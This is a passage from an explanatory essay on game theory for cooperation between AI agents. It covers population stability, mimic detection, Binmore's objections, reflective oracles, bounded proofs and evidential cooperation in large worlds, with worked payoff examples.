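| Dependency or embedded equilibrium | Passes if a defector would expect its partner to defect with probability 1/2 or more | Fails | Fails |
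| Similarity equilibrium | Passes if similarity is at least 1/2 | Fails | Fails |
| Program equilibrium between FairBots | Doesn't apply, since the programs have no later choice | Defectors can't spread at first, but unconditional cooperators can drift in | Passes |
| Thresholds on a measured difference | Doesn't apply, for the same reason | Slightly less cooperative policies can spread | Passes |

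Agents in a dependency, similarity or embedded equilibrium cooperate because they believe their choices are linked, and they cooperate even when their partner's choice isn't linked to theirs. A defector that enters a population of such agents gets 3 from each of them, while they get 2 from one another. A designer who replaces one of them with a defector makes the same gain.

FairBots respond to what their partner's code does, so a program that always defects earns only 1 against them. But CooperateBot earns 2 against a FairBot, the same as another FairBot would, so it can become common by chance. Once CooperateBots make up more than half the population, a few defectors would earn more than the FairBots. PrudentBot prevents this by defecting against CooperateBot.

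The population and designer tests can give different answers because a designer chooses a policy against a fixed opponent, whereas a variant that spreads also meets copies of itself. In the earlier example, which used the noisy thresholds from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, lowering one threshold from 1 to 0.9 left that designer's payoff tied at 2. But two policies with thresholds of 0.9 get 1.9 from each other, while a policy with a threshold of 1 gets only 1.7 against one of them, so the less cooperative variant can spread. By the same calculation, a slightly lower threshold can then spread, and so on down to zero, where every policy defects. This depends on the tie, and wouldn't happen if cooperating gave the other player more than 2.

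Mutual defection can fail the population test too. In a review of Robert Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the game theorist Ken Binmore remarked that cooperation can evolve as long as a mutant can recognise a copy of itself. In a population of defectors, a program that cooperates only with its copies gets 1 from each defector and 2 from each copy, so it outscores the defectors once it has any copies to meet. Binmore still denies that similarity makes it rational to cooperate.

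### Binmore's objection to the symmetry argument

Binmore (2007), in *Game Theory*, calls the symmetry argument the "fallacy of the twins". He accepts that two rational people who face the same problem will choose the same action, but denies that Alice may therefore compare only the outcomes in which she and Bob choose the same action. Because Bob is rational, he won't take the irrational action, and Alice can't make him take it by taking it herself.

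This leaves open which action is rational, but only defection is consistent with the assumption that both players are rational. If cooperation were rational, Alice could count on Bob to cooperate, and she would get 3 by defecting instead of 2 by cooperating, so cooperation wouldn't be rational. If defection is rational, Bob defects, and Alice gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, makes the first half of this argument with prison sentences. If both prisoners stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten. Silence appears to give a shorter expected sentence if the probability that the prisoners' choices match is above about 71%. But a prisoner who plans to stay silent, and expects the other to do the same, can save a year by confessing. Collins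 concludes that the plan is unstable and that the 71% threshold depends on wrongly treating two causally separate decisions as dependent.

Binmore also argues that agents who are only probably alike aren't playing the prisoner's dilemma if their choices are correlated at all, because they aren't choosing independently. The symmetry argument would be correct for identical twins whose genes fixed their behaviour, if the question were which behaviour best promoted their fitness, but that would be a game with one player. He thinks defenders of cooperation keep giving correct analyses of games other than the prisoner's dilemma.

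Binmore finds the same mistake in the claim that every vote counts. One vote almost never decides a large election, so pundits tell a voter to count the votes of everyone who thinks as she does. If there are 10,000 such people, their combined votes might well matter. He answers that the others will still vote even if she stays at home.

### The premise in dispute

A defender of acausal cooperation can reply that Binmore assumes how Alice should imagine acting differently: Bob stays rational, and she alone departs from what reason requires. If Alice and Bob are copies of a deterministic program with the same input, that could happen only if one machine had a fault. Under functional decision theory, she instead supposes that the shared program returns a different answer. Neither symmetry nor the payoffs determine which supposition is right.

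Collins also infers statistical independence from causal independence when he dismisses the matching probability, an inference that Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus call a fallacy. Binmore could reserve the name "prisoner's dilemma" for games in which the moves are both causally and statistically independent. Two copies would then be playing a different game with the same payoff table, and we would still have to ask what they should do in it.

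The decision theories therefore divide over the disputed premise that the other player's action stays fixed when an agent imagines acting differently. Binmore relies on a related assumption when he argues that Newcomb's problem is contradictory because Bob, who moves first, knows Alice's choice, and yet Alice has more than one choice. His opponents would reply that a deterministic program has more than one choice, in the only sense that matters, if it hasn't yet worked out what it will do.

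Even so, the objection seriously weakens Hofstadter's version of the argument, since rational players might all conclude that they should defect. The argument is stronger for two copies of one program, because they will make the same choice whatever rationality requires. It is weaker for the voters, whose similar politics give little reason to think that one voter's private decision to stay at home reflects a process they all share.

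### Mimics

Binmore also criticises a second route to cooperation, through dispositions that others can see. In his example, a player with the CLINT disposition cooperates only with another CLINT, and a player with the JOHN disposition always defects. If players could bind themselves to a disposition and show it truthfully, CLINT would never do worse than JOHN, and two CLINTs would cooperate. Binmore doubts that people can do either, and notes that acting and poker depend on people being able to fake their dispositions. He adds that even if they could, they would be playing a game in which they choose dispositions, and the solution to that game doesn't make cooperation rational in the prisoner's dilemma itself.

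Software can bind itself more easily than people can, but others may still misread it. A simple model, offered here only as an illustration, shows how reliable the reading must be. A population contains a share x of cooperators, and the rest are mimics that look similar but always defect. Agents meet at random and play the running example once. Cooperators always recognise each other. A cooperator that meets a mimic detects it with probability q and defects, and otherwise it cooperates and gets 0. (This q has nothing to do with the distribution used in embedded equilibrium.) The average payoffs are:

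Cooperator: 2x + q(1 − x)

Mimic: 1 + 2x(1 − q)

Cooperators do better than mimics when their share of the population, x, is greater than (1 − q)/q, where q is the probability that they detect a mimic. If they detect 80% of mimics, they need to make up more than a quarter of the population. If they detect half or fewer, they can't resist mimics even when nearly everyone is a cooperator. The limit is 1/2 again because q is also the conditional difference between sending a cooperator and sending a mimic into a population of cooperators. The partner cooperates with a cooperator with probability 1 and with a mimic with probability 1 − q.

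Higher stakes make detection less important. With a payoff of 10 for mutual cooperation and 11 for a lone defector, cooperators can resist mimics if q is above 1/10, the same threshold Kundu and colleagues calculate for similarity in that game.

| Probability of detecting a mimic | Share of cooperators needed in the running example | Share needed if mutual cooperation pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Impossible | 0.44 |
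| 0.5 | Impossible | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Cooperators take over if they start above the required share, and mimics take over if cooperators start below it. A few cooperators therefore can't establish themselves among mimics unless detection is perfect. False alarms raise the required share. If each cooperator mistakes a fellow cooperator for a mimic 10% of the time, the share needed at q = 0.8 rises from 0.25 to about 0.29.

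The model treats q as constant, but successful detection would probably lower it in two ways. First, mimics that are harder to detect earn more, so detection should get worse if the signs of similarity are easy to copy. Second, once mimics are rare, cooperators that stop checking their partners do as well as those that keep checking, or better if checking takes any effort. At q = 0.8, mimics can return once more than 37.5% of cooperators have stopped checking.

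Cooperators benefit when agents meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. Suppose each agent meets its own kind with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A rare mimic then fails if (1 − q)(1 − r) is less than 1/2, where q is the probability that a mimic is detected. A value of 30% for both q and r is just enough, but 30% for only one of them, with the other at zero, is not.

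### Variants in simulated populations

The simulations by Duclaux and colleagues are more encouraging, since populations of fully transparent programs ended up cooperating. But a simulation can test cooperators only against the variants it includes.

Simulations described in Binmore's review show that which strategies survive can depend on which ones are present at the start and whether new ones can arise. Axelrod ran a tournament of 63 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and simulated evolution among them. Tit for tat was the most common survivor, but in a later replication by Linster it made up only a little more than a sixth of the final population. When Linster started instead with every machine that has at most two internal states, the population usually moved to a mixture in which more than half played a strategy that never forgives a defection. In longer simulations by Probst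 that allowed new strategies to arise, programs that first try to exploit their partner eventually won.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes a similar competition between agents built on the language model Kimi-K2, which played games through programs that can read each other's code. The population began with equal numbers of three types: agents that pursued their payoff cooperatively, agents that pursued it deceptively, and agents that simply maximised it. In one of the games, the Coin Game, the simple maximisers displaced both the cooperative and the deceptive agents from most starting mixtures.

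Beliefs can compete, just as programs can. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) considers agents who have different models of a game and meet in pairs. Each agent adopts the belief its model allows that best fits its data, then plays optimally given that belief. A model resists an entrant if the agents who hold it earn at least as much as those who hold the entrant. By this standard, a belief in linked choices can't resist scepticism if its holders cooperate with everyone while sceptics defect, because the sceptics earn more. This is true even if the believers reason flawlessly from what they believe.

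### Revising beliefs without losing the link

Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus also use the mathematics of evolution, but they apply it to deliberation. Following Skyrms, they reinterpret a changing population as one player's changing beliefs. The player assigns a probability to each combination of actions, including her own, and assumes that the other players share these beliefs. She then revises them in small steps by one of three rules:

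- Excess payoff: raise the probability of any action whose conditional expected payoff is above its player's current average.
- Best response: move probability towards each player's actions with the highest conditional expected payoff.
- Joint best response: move probability only towards combinations in which every player's action is a best response.

They prove that under each rule the beliefs stop changing exactly when they form a dependency equilibrium. They don't prove that the beliefs ever stop changing, and the corresponding rules for Nash equilibrium have the same limitation. Players who revise privately may also settle on different equilibria, unless they start from suitable beliefs.

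The three researchers acknowledge a further weakness in the excess payoff and best response rules. These rules adjust each player's probabilities separately, which can weaken the belief that the choices are linked. Suppose a player in the running example gives mutual cooperation and mutual defection a probability of 0.4 each, and each mismatch 0.1. The conditional difference is 0.6, so cooperation looks better. If she then converts 10% of defections into cooperation, independently for each player, the difference falls to 0.49, and defection looks better. Huttegger's model of deliberation also removes the correlation, but through a separate process. As *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains, that process can continue after the agent's choice probabilities have settled, because it doesn't depend on them.

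The joint rule preserves the link. If the same player instead moves 10% of the total probability to mutual cooperation, the conditional difference rises to about 0.64. Further steps make her almost certain that both will cooperate, but she still thinks that a defector would meet a cooperator only 20% of the time, as she did at the start, because the rule never revises this off-path belief. Spohn and his co-authors suggest that players might arrive at linked beliefs by recording which combinations of actions occur, instead of how often each player takes each action. This seems sensible, but the record would reveal a link only if one existed.

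None of these rules introduces a variant strategy that earns more and spreads. The researchers note that a stable population must withstand changes in how many agents use each strategy, while deliberation only has to reach a point where the player's own procedure no longer changes her beliefs. Their results therefore support dependency equilibrium on the deviation test but not on the population test.

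### The designer's incentive

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that different people may deploy copies or near copies of the same software agent. They also describe two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it. Each values a dollar it spends cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units, and cares nothing for the other town's streets. Measured in tens of thousands of units, each fund gets 4 if both give to the climate and 3 if both clean streets. If only one cleans streets, it gets 5 and the other gets 2. Each payoff is 2 higher than in the running example.

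Suppose both funds let copies of one agent decide, and each copy gives to the climate because it expects the other to do the same. The conditional difference between the agents is 1. The director of one fund can still add a rule that sends its money to her own town. The other fund's agent doesn't learn of the change and still gives to the climate, so the first fund gets 5 instead of 4. This is an ordinary causal choice, and a causal decision theorist would add the rule. An evidential decision theorist would too, unless she thought the other director's decision was closely enough linked to her own. The agents' shared code is no evidence of such a link between the directors. If both directors add the rule, each fund gets 3.

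The agents' reasoning can be faultless, because the director changes which agent plays. Program equilibrium analyses the designers' choice instead, but this helps only if replacing an agent changes what its partner learns. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the measure of difference is constant, the equilibria between designers lead to exactly the same play as the Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the running example is mutual defection.

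### Taking away the option to replace one agent

Shared training makes agents similar when they leave the developer, but a customer may later give one of them different instructions, pass its decisions through a filter or buy another agent. The designer's option therefore disappears only if the customer can't change the decision. A provider that controls every copy's decisions faces Binmore's one-player game, in which each customer gets 2 if the copies cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only a share s of its customers' partners use the same provider, and the others choose independently, cooperation raises its customers' average payoff when s is above 1/2. The same condition applies to agents that might run the same function, but here the provider's choice causes the copies to cooperate.

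Verification instead lets the partner respond to a replacement. As with mimics, substituting a defector is unprofitable only if the partner's chance of detecting it before acting is above 1/2. The check must cover everything that affects the agent's decision, including instructions and any later filter, so a certificate that two agents share an underlying model would not be enough. The designer must also be unable to change the agent after the check.

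Designers who can't verify a finished agent might bind themselves in stages. Conitzer and Oesterheld compare this to nuclear disarmament, in which each side gives up some options once it has confirmed that the other has done so. Neither side must ever have a reason to stop, and determining whether a schedule that meets this condition exists is computationally hard in general. If the players can also rule out particular ways of randomising, they can always reach cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld think this suits AI systems, whose designers could take turns adding lines of code that exclude certain probabilities of defecting.

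Inspection after the game comes too late for the partner to respond, but it can make a replacement unprofitable if the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain of 1. If inspection catches one replacement in five, the penalty must be more than 5. Someone must also be able to identify the designer and collect the penalty, which is impossible if the two sides can never affect each other.

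## What limited computation allows

An agent doesn't have to predict its partner if the partner is an exact copy with the same input. If the partner runs a different program, the agent has to work out how the partner's choice depends on the agent's own, while the partner may be trying to do the same.

### Why mutual prediction is hard

Two programs that decide what to do by simulating each other never finish, however fast their computers are. Simulating a program takes at least as many steps as running it, and acting on the result takes at least one more, so each program would have to take more steps than the other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes Binmore's version of this point, that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

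A program might avoid the loop by analysing the other's code instead of running it, but no analysis works for every program. Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether any two programs act alike. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and the code of CooperateBot, which always cooperates. The new program defects if the checker reports that the two act alike, and cooperates otherwise. The report is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. Fallenstein and colleagues use a similar paradox to rule out a general method for predicting what programs do.

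A checker can still handle some programs. It can confirm that two programs have identical text, and it can run any program that is certain to stop within a million steps. But running a program for a million steps and then acting on the result takes more than a million steps, so two agents limited to a million steps each can't both check each other this way.

In some games, perfect mutual prediction would be contradictory even with unlimited computing power. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic and each foresees the other's choice, whichever would lose will switch. The prisoner's dilemma has the opposite problem of allowing more than one consistent outcome. If each player copies the move it expects from the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are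 both consistent.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Agents that can't calculate each other's moves might learn them from experience. Standard Bayesian agents will learn them if their beliefs have a grain of truth, meaning that each agent gives positive prior probability to the policy the other actually follows. This condition is hard to meet when the other agent is also Bayesian, because its policy is a best response to its own beliefs and may not be among the policies the first agent considers.

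*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in the set cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever prior a player has over these policies, its best response is also one of them. Two such players therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up cooperating forever or defecting forever. If tit for tat is added to the set, the best response may fall outside it. For example, a player that has defected may now have reason to try cooperating again, in case its partner responds by cooperating, but no policy in the set resumes cooperation first.

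Adding the missing policy doesn't solve the problem because, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, it changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best response. The new best response may then be missing from the first player's set. The players need a set that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

The set of all computer programs is too small to include a Bayesian player that gives some weight to every program and relies on the resulting predictions. Suppose a program could compute those predictions. Another program could then compute them too and always make the move they imply is less likely. The player would never learn to predict this second program, although it should learn to predict any program to which it gives weight. This contradiction shows that no program can compute the player's predictions.

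### What learning would achieve

Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem describes what happens when standard agents have a grain of truth. It covers infinitely repeated games in which players see all past moves, know their own payoffs, hold independent beliefs about each opponent and always play a best response to those beliefs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) states the result as follows: for any ε above zero, there is almost surely a time after which play closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its policy.

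This doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Always defect* is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that which equilibrium agents reach depends on their priors and on chance. Any cooperation they reach comes from the threat of retaliation.

The economist John Nachbar proved that the conditions for learning are hard to meet together. In Wyeth and colleagues' summary, no set of policies for a repeated game like matching pennies can have all four of these properties:

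- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other.
- Caution and symmetry: the set also contains simple variations of its policies, such as the same policy with the names of the actions exchanged.
- Purity: for every randomising policy in the set, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response within the set.

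The theorem applies only to games in which no player has a dominant action, so it doesn't cover the running example. This is why the small set of unforgiving policies could work there. An agent built to play many kinds of game may also face games that the theorem does cover.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a related obstacle. Suppose the payoffs in matching pennies change by tiny random amounts. A rational player randomises only if its two actions look exactly equally good, which now almost never happens. The players therefore act deterministically, and either they fail to predict each other or one fails to exploit what it has learned.

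### Reflective oracles

In computation theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer in general. A halting oracle reports whether an ordinary program will ever stop. Two players that both used one still couldn't always predict each other, so it would not end the regress. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore defined a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle.

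Each question has the form "does machine M return 1 with probability greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This exception removes the paradox of the contrary program, which asks whether it will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

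An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It first scales its payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, then describes a machine that returns 1 with probability:

(1 + value of action 1 − value of action 0) / 2

This probability exceeds 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent can choose by asking the oracle one question. In the running example, dividing every payoff by 3 makes defecting worth 1/3 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If action 1 is defecting, the probability is 2/3, so the agent defects.

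These agents follow causal decision theory (CDT). Fallenstein and colleagues prove that they always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. Ending the regress therefore doesn't produce cooperation unless the agents also use a different decision rule.

Even with a different rule, the outcome can depend on the oracle. Suppose two programs each ask an oracle whether the other is more likely than not to cooperate, then cooperate if the answer is yes and defect if it is no. One reflective oracle makes both cooperate, another makes both defect, and a third makes each choose at random. If the programs consulted different oracles, one could cooperate while the other defected, so sharing an oracle is rather like already sharing a convention. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle,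 but suggest that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### Learning with a reflective oracle

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to give the first general solution to the grain-of-truth problem. Their solution uses the set of all environments that a machine with a given reflective oracle can produce. A Bayesian agent that considers this whole set can itself run on such a machine, so an environment containing that agent is also in the set.

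Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the solution because the solution does not meet the theorem's purity condition. The set includes some randomising policies for which every deterministic policy in the set eventually takes an action that the randomising policy would never take. Foster and Young's argument also fails, because the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that a program can approach one. The program lists all possible questions and guesses the answers to the first few with limited precision. It checks whether the guesses are consistent by running the machines for a limited number of steps, then moves on to more questions and greater precision. If it reaches a dead end, it revises earlier guesses. Every answer eventually settles, but nobody can tell when. Such functions are called limit-computable.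 An agent that must act by a deadline would have to use a preliminary answer without knowing how wrong it might be.

Learning can also fail if the agents don't know what game they are playing. In one example, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The second wins only a third of the time, but each believes that if it changed its play, it would probably win nothing from then on, so neither experiments.

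Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. These agents come to play nearly best responses in any computable game. But they don't generally learn what would happen in situations they never reach, so the gap in off-path beliefs remains.

Wyeth and colleagues later extended the construction to more than two actions and proved that it meets Kalai and Lehrer's conditions when the repeated game is known. They also showed that an agent with a reflective oracle can choose its next move by predicting its own later moves instead of planning them. All their results remain limit-computable.

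### The Reflective Universal Inductor

Meulemans and colleagues adapted reflective oracles to embedded agents, which predict their own actions along with everything else, and proposed an alternative called the Reflective Universal Inductor. Its oracle answers questions about one predictor, ρ, such as whether ρ gives the next symbol in a sequence more than a certain probability of being 1. This predictor averages the predictions of all programs that can consult the oracle. Some of these programs describe agents that use ρ, so ρ has to predict agents that rely on its own predictions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent ρ exists.

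The new oracle, ρ, treats programs that never produce an answer more naturally, because it leaves out their missing probability, while a reflective oracle may assign it to any answer. But every agent must use the same prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions before it acts, so it can plan a fixed number of steps ahead but not over an unlimited future. The shared prior is a particularly strong assumption, because in the earlier example of agents that might be copies, small differences in the prior were enough to make nearly identical agents stop cooperating.

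The proof shows that ρ exists, but no program can compute it exactly, because ρ gives weight to every program, including the contrary program, which would again defeat it. Real agents can use a learned approximation, such as a neural network trained to predict both actions and observations, but the theorems don't establish how closely it must match ρ.

### Proofs of limited length

Proof-based cooperation is much closer to what ordinary computers can do. The original FairBot may need to search forever for a proof that its partner cooperates. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a version that considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none.

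Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. Suppose that a proof system can prove the following for every k:

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true

Suppose the system can prove, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof within the limit f(k). If f grows fast enough, the system can then prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For two FairBots, let p(k) be "both cooperate when their limit is k", and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof within the limit, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. This meets the condition, so the two FairBots cooperate whenever k is above the threshold.

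How fast f must grow depends on how long the proofs are. A proof about a particular k has to include k, which takes about log k symbols to write. The argument also needs proofs that other proofs exist, and these may be longer than the originals. If E(n) is the length needed to prove that an n-character proof exists, then for any constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed E(c log k) by an ever larger factor. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a system designed for easy checking, so f would only have to grow faster than log k. A limit of k characters would then be ample, since the binary logarithm of a million is about 20.

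The theorem doesn't give a value for the threshold, however. If k is too small for either program to find the proof it needs, both defect, even though each would have cooperated after finding one. This lowers each program's payoff from 2 to 1.

Programs that cooperate by default can lose in a different way. Critch and colleagues consider CUPOD, which cooperates unless it proves that its partner will defect. If its proofs are limited to 10 characters, it can't find even the simple proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. A limit of a billion characters is enough to find the proof, so CUPOD defects and gets 1.

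A naive search for proofs can be impossible even with a modest limit on their length. The programs described by Critch and colleagues try every string in alphabetical order, and even a two-symbol alphabet gives about 10^301 strings of up to 1,000 characters. Practical theorem provers use heuristics to avoid most of this work. Oesterheld has argued that simulation takes less computation than proof, but Critch and colleagues reply that proof can be faster if the search starts with hypotheses that would complete the loop of reasoning between the agents.

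### Agents of unequal power

Critch proves that two FairBots with unequal search limits cooperate whenever both limits exceed a common threshold, provided that each also extends its search according to the length of the other's code. With efficient encoding, this extension must grow slightly faster than linearly with that length. A FairBot that can search a thousand times further than necessary still gets a payoff of 2, the same as its partner.

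If the weaker program has too low a limit to find a proof, it defects. The stronger program then can't prove that the weaker one cooperates, so it defects too. The stronger side therefore has a reason to write code that is easy to analyse. It could also send the weaker program a proof, which takes much less work to check than to find, but this requires contact.

The problem is harder when only the stronger agent can predict the other. Suppose the stronger agent simulates the weaker one and learns its move in advance. If the stronger agent treats that move as settled, the conditional difference is zero, so it defects. A weaker agent that expects this will defect too, and each gets a payoff of 1.

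A stronger agent that chooses its policy before running the simulation, as updateless decision theory recommends, has another option. It can commit to matching whatever move it predicts. Let c be the probability that the weaker agent cooperates if the stronger one's policy is to match, and d the probability that it cooperates if the policy is always to defect. The stronger agent's expected payoffs are:

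Match: 2c + (1 − c) = 1 + c

Always defect: 3d + (1 − d) = 1 + 2d

Matching is better than always defecting when c is more than twice d. If the weaker agent's choice doesn't depend on the stronger one's policy, c equals d, and always defecting is better unless the weaker agent never cooperates. So the ability to predict does not by itself give the stronger agent a reason to cooperate. The weaker agent must also be able to tell, at least roughly, what kind of policy it faces.

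The weaker agent doesn't need to fully simulate the stronger agent. Suppose it guesses the stronger agent's policy correctly with probability r, and cooperates only when it guesses that the stronger agent will match. It then cooperates with probability c = r if the stronger agent's policy is to match, and d = 1 − r if it isn't, so matching is better for the stronger agent when r exceeds 2/3. The weaker agent should cooperate when it thinks matching is more than 50% likely.

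Without contact, the weaker agent's guess could still depend on the stronger agent's policy if both follow the same short argument for matching. But the stronger agent may keep reasoning after the weaker one stops, and find a reason to exploit the weaker agent. This is like the earlier example in which two programs share a module and one then runs a private check. More computing power can weaken the link between the guess and the policy by giving one agent more opportunities to depart from their shared reasoning.

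Some supporters of acausal cooperation argue that strong agents should help weaker ones because they may meet someone stronger. In the running example, an agent loses 1 by cooperating with a weaker agent and gains 2 when a stronger one cooperates with it. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability h that it will meet one stronger partner for each weaker one, and that its own cooperation raises that partner's chance of cooperating by δ. The argument works only if h × δ exceeds 1/2. An agent that is confident of being the strongest has no such reason to help, and all the weaker agents depend on its choice.

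### What approximate prediction can support

Cooperation doesn't require perfect prediction, and it tolerates more failures when the partner making the prediction can tell that it has failed. Suppose the partner tries to predict an agent's move and match it, and takes a fixed default action if it runs out of time. The conditional difference is then the probability that the prediction finishes in time, which must exceed 50%. If the partner always gets an answer but can't tell when it is wrong, its predictions must be right more than 75% of the time.

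The agent must also allow for the chance that its partner isn't trying to match it. If there is an 80% chance that the partner is trying, and a 70% chance that its prediction then finishes in time, the conditional difference is 0.56, just enough for cooperation. If the chance of finishing in time is only 60%, the difference is 0.48 and defecting is better.

Limited computing power is no obstacle for exact copies with identical limits, because both run out of time at the same point and take the same default action. Cooperation is less reliable when the same program runs on unequal machines. Suppose the program needs ten seconds to complete an argument for cooperating, and defects if it runs out of time first. A copy with twelve seconds cooperates, while a copy with eight seconds defects and gets a payoff of 3. The copy that finishes should cooperate only if it thinks its partner had more than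 a 50% chance of finishing too.

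## Agents with different goals and the choice among agreements

Two agents that expect to make the same choice only have to compare the outcomes in which they do. This settles the running example, because both players prefer the same one of these outcomes. This comparison helps less when the agents must take different roles, or when they want different things and "the same choice" has no obvious meaning.

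In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives a version in which both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Exact copies can avoid the crash by both swerving. But suppose the cars are at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, and neither gets across if both wait. The copies then need a rule that assigns them different actions, as in the earlier game where matching actions earned nothing. "The northbound car goes first" and "the southbound car goes first" would work equally well.

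### Cooperation in a large universe

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) applied acausal cooperation to agents with different values. He assumed that the universe contains many civilisations beyond each other's reach, and that some of their members reason alike and care about what happens elsewhere. Suppose someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little of it remains. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to her, or build a thriving society that is worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an art lover may live among plenty of art and much suffering. If the two decide alike, each gets more of what they value when they serve the other's values.

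This is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. Acausal trade is a broader term that also covers isolated agents who reach an agreement by simulating each other.

Oesterheld illustrates the benefit with n agents whose decisions match perfectly. Each can produce u units of value for itself, or v units for each of k others picked at random. If they all help, each agent receives help from k others on average, so helping is better when kv is greater than u. An agent doesn't need to help the same agents that help it, and it doesn't matter how many unrelated agents defect.

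He adds that weak links between agents' decisions may be enough. If one agent's cooperation raises the chance that each of a billion others will cooperate by one percentage point, it should expect ten million more cooperators. However, some of them will share its values, and when they help agents with different values, they do less to promote their own.

### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, includes this cost. Each player in the model is a civilisation in its own part of the universe. Its type describes its values and what it can do for each type's values. All players start from the same probabilities for everyone's types, and each then updates on its own type. A player of type t gives probability p(t′ | t) to any other player being of type t′. If contributions from different places simply add up, the player expects:

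EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

Here u(t′, t) is how much each player of type t′ contributes to the values of type t. Adding up these contributions suits someone who cares about total welfare, but not someone who cares about average welfare across the universe.

In one example, each player is equally likely to be one of two types. A cooperator contributes 2 to each type's values, while a defector contributes 3 to its own type's values and nothing to the other's. If everyone makes the same choice and there is only one other player, a player expects 4 from cooperating and 4.5 from defecting, so cooperation isn't worthwhile even though their choices always match. With ten other players, it expects 22 from cooperating and 18 from defecting. A player always loses 1 by cooperating itself, but each other player who cooperates with it adds an expected 0.5.

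Treutlein uses a version of dependency equilibrium that allows for types. As in Spohn's version, many outcomes qualify, including any plan that leaves every type at least as well off as if everyone served their own values. The model therefore allows trade but doesn't determine its terms. To choose among the outcomes, Treutlein uses bargaining theory, which selects one outcome from those the players could reach, given what each would get without an agreement (the disagreement point). The players never bargain, so a bargaining solution can help only if each expects the others to follow it.

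### A trade with numbers

In an example that Treutlein adapts from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit either spends on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. Returns on Bob's values diminish separately for Alice's spending and Bob's. If Alice spends x units on them and Bob spends y, Bob gets √(2x) + √(2y). If each spends everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

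Both can do better because Alice's first units are worth more to Bob than his own last ones. An efficient agreement has them spend the same amount on Bob, since otherwise they could give him more at no cost to Alice. Any amount between 1.25 and 2.5 units each leaves neither worse off than no agreement. Several rules for choosing the amount give different answers:

| Agreement | Each spends on Bob | Alice gets | Bob gets |
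|---|---|---|---|
| Best for Alice without making Bob worse off | 1.25 | 12.50 | 3.16 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 2.02 | 10.96 | 4.02 |
| Best for Bob without making Alice worse off | 2.50 | 10.00 | 4.47 |
| Armstrong's proposal | 0.63 | 13.75 | 2.24 |

The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two agents' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain if both agents devoted all their resources to its goals. Armstrong's proposal also measures each agent's gain as a fraction of that maximum, but it maximizes the sum of the two fractions.

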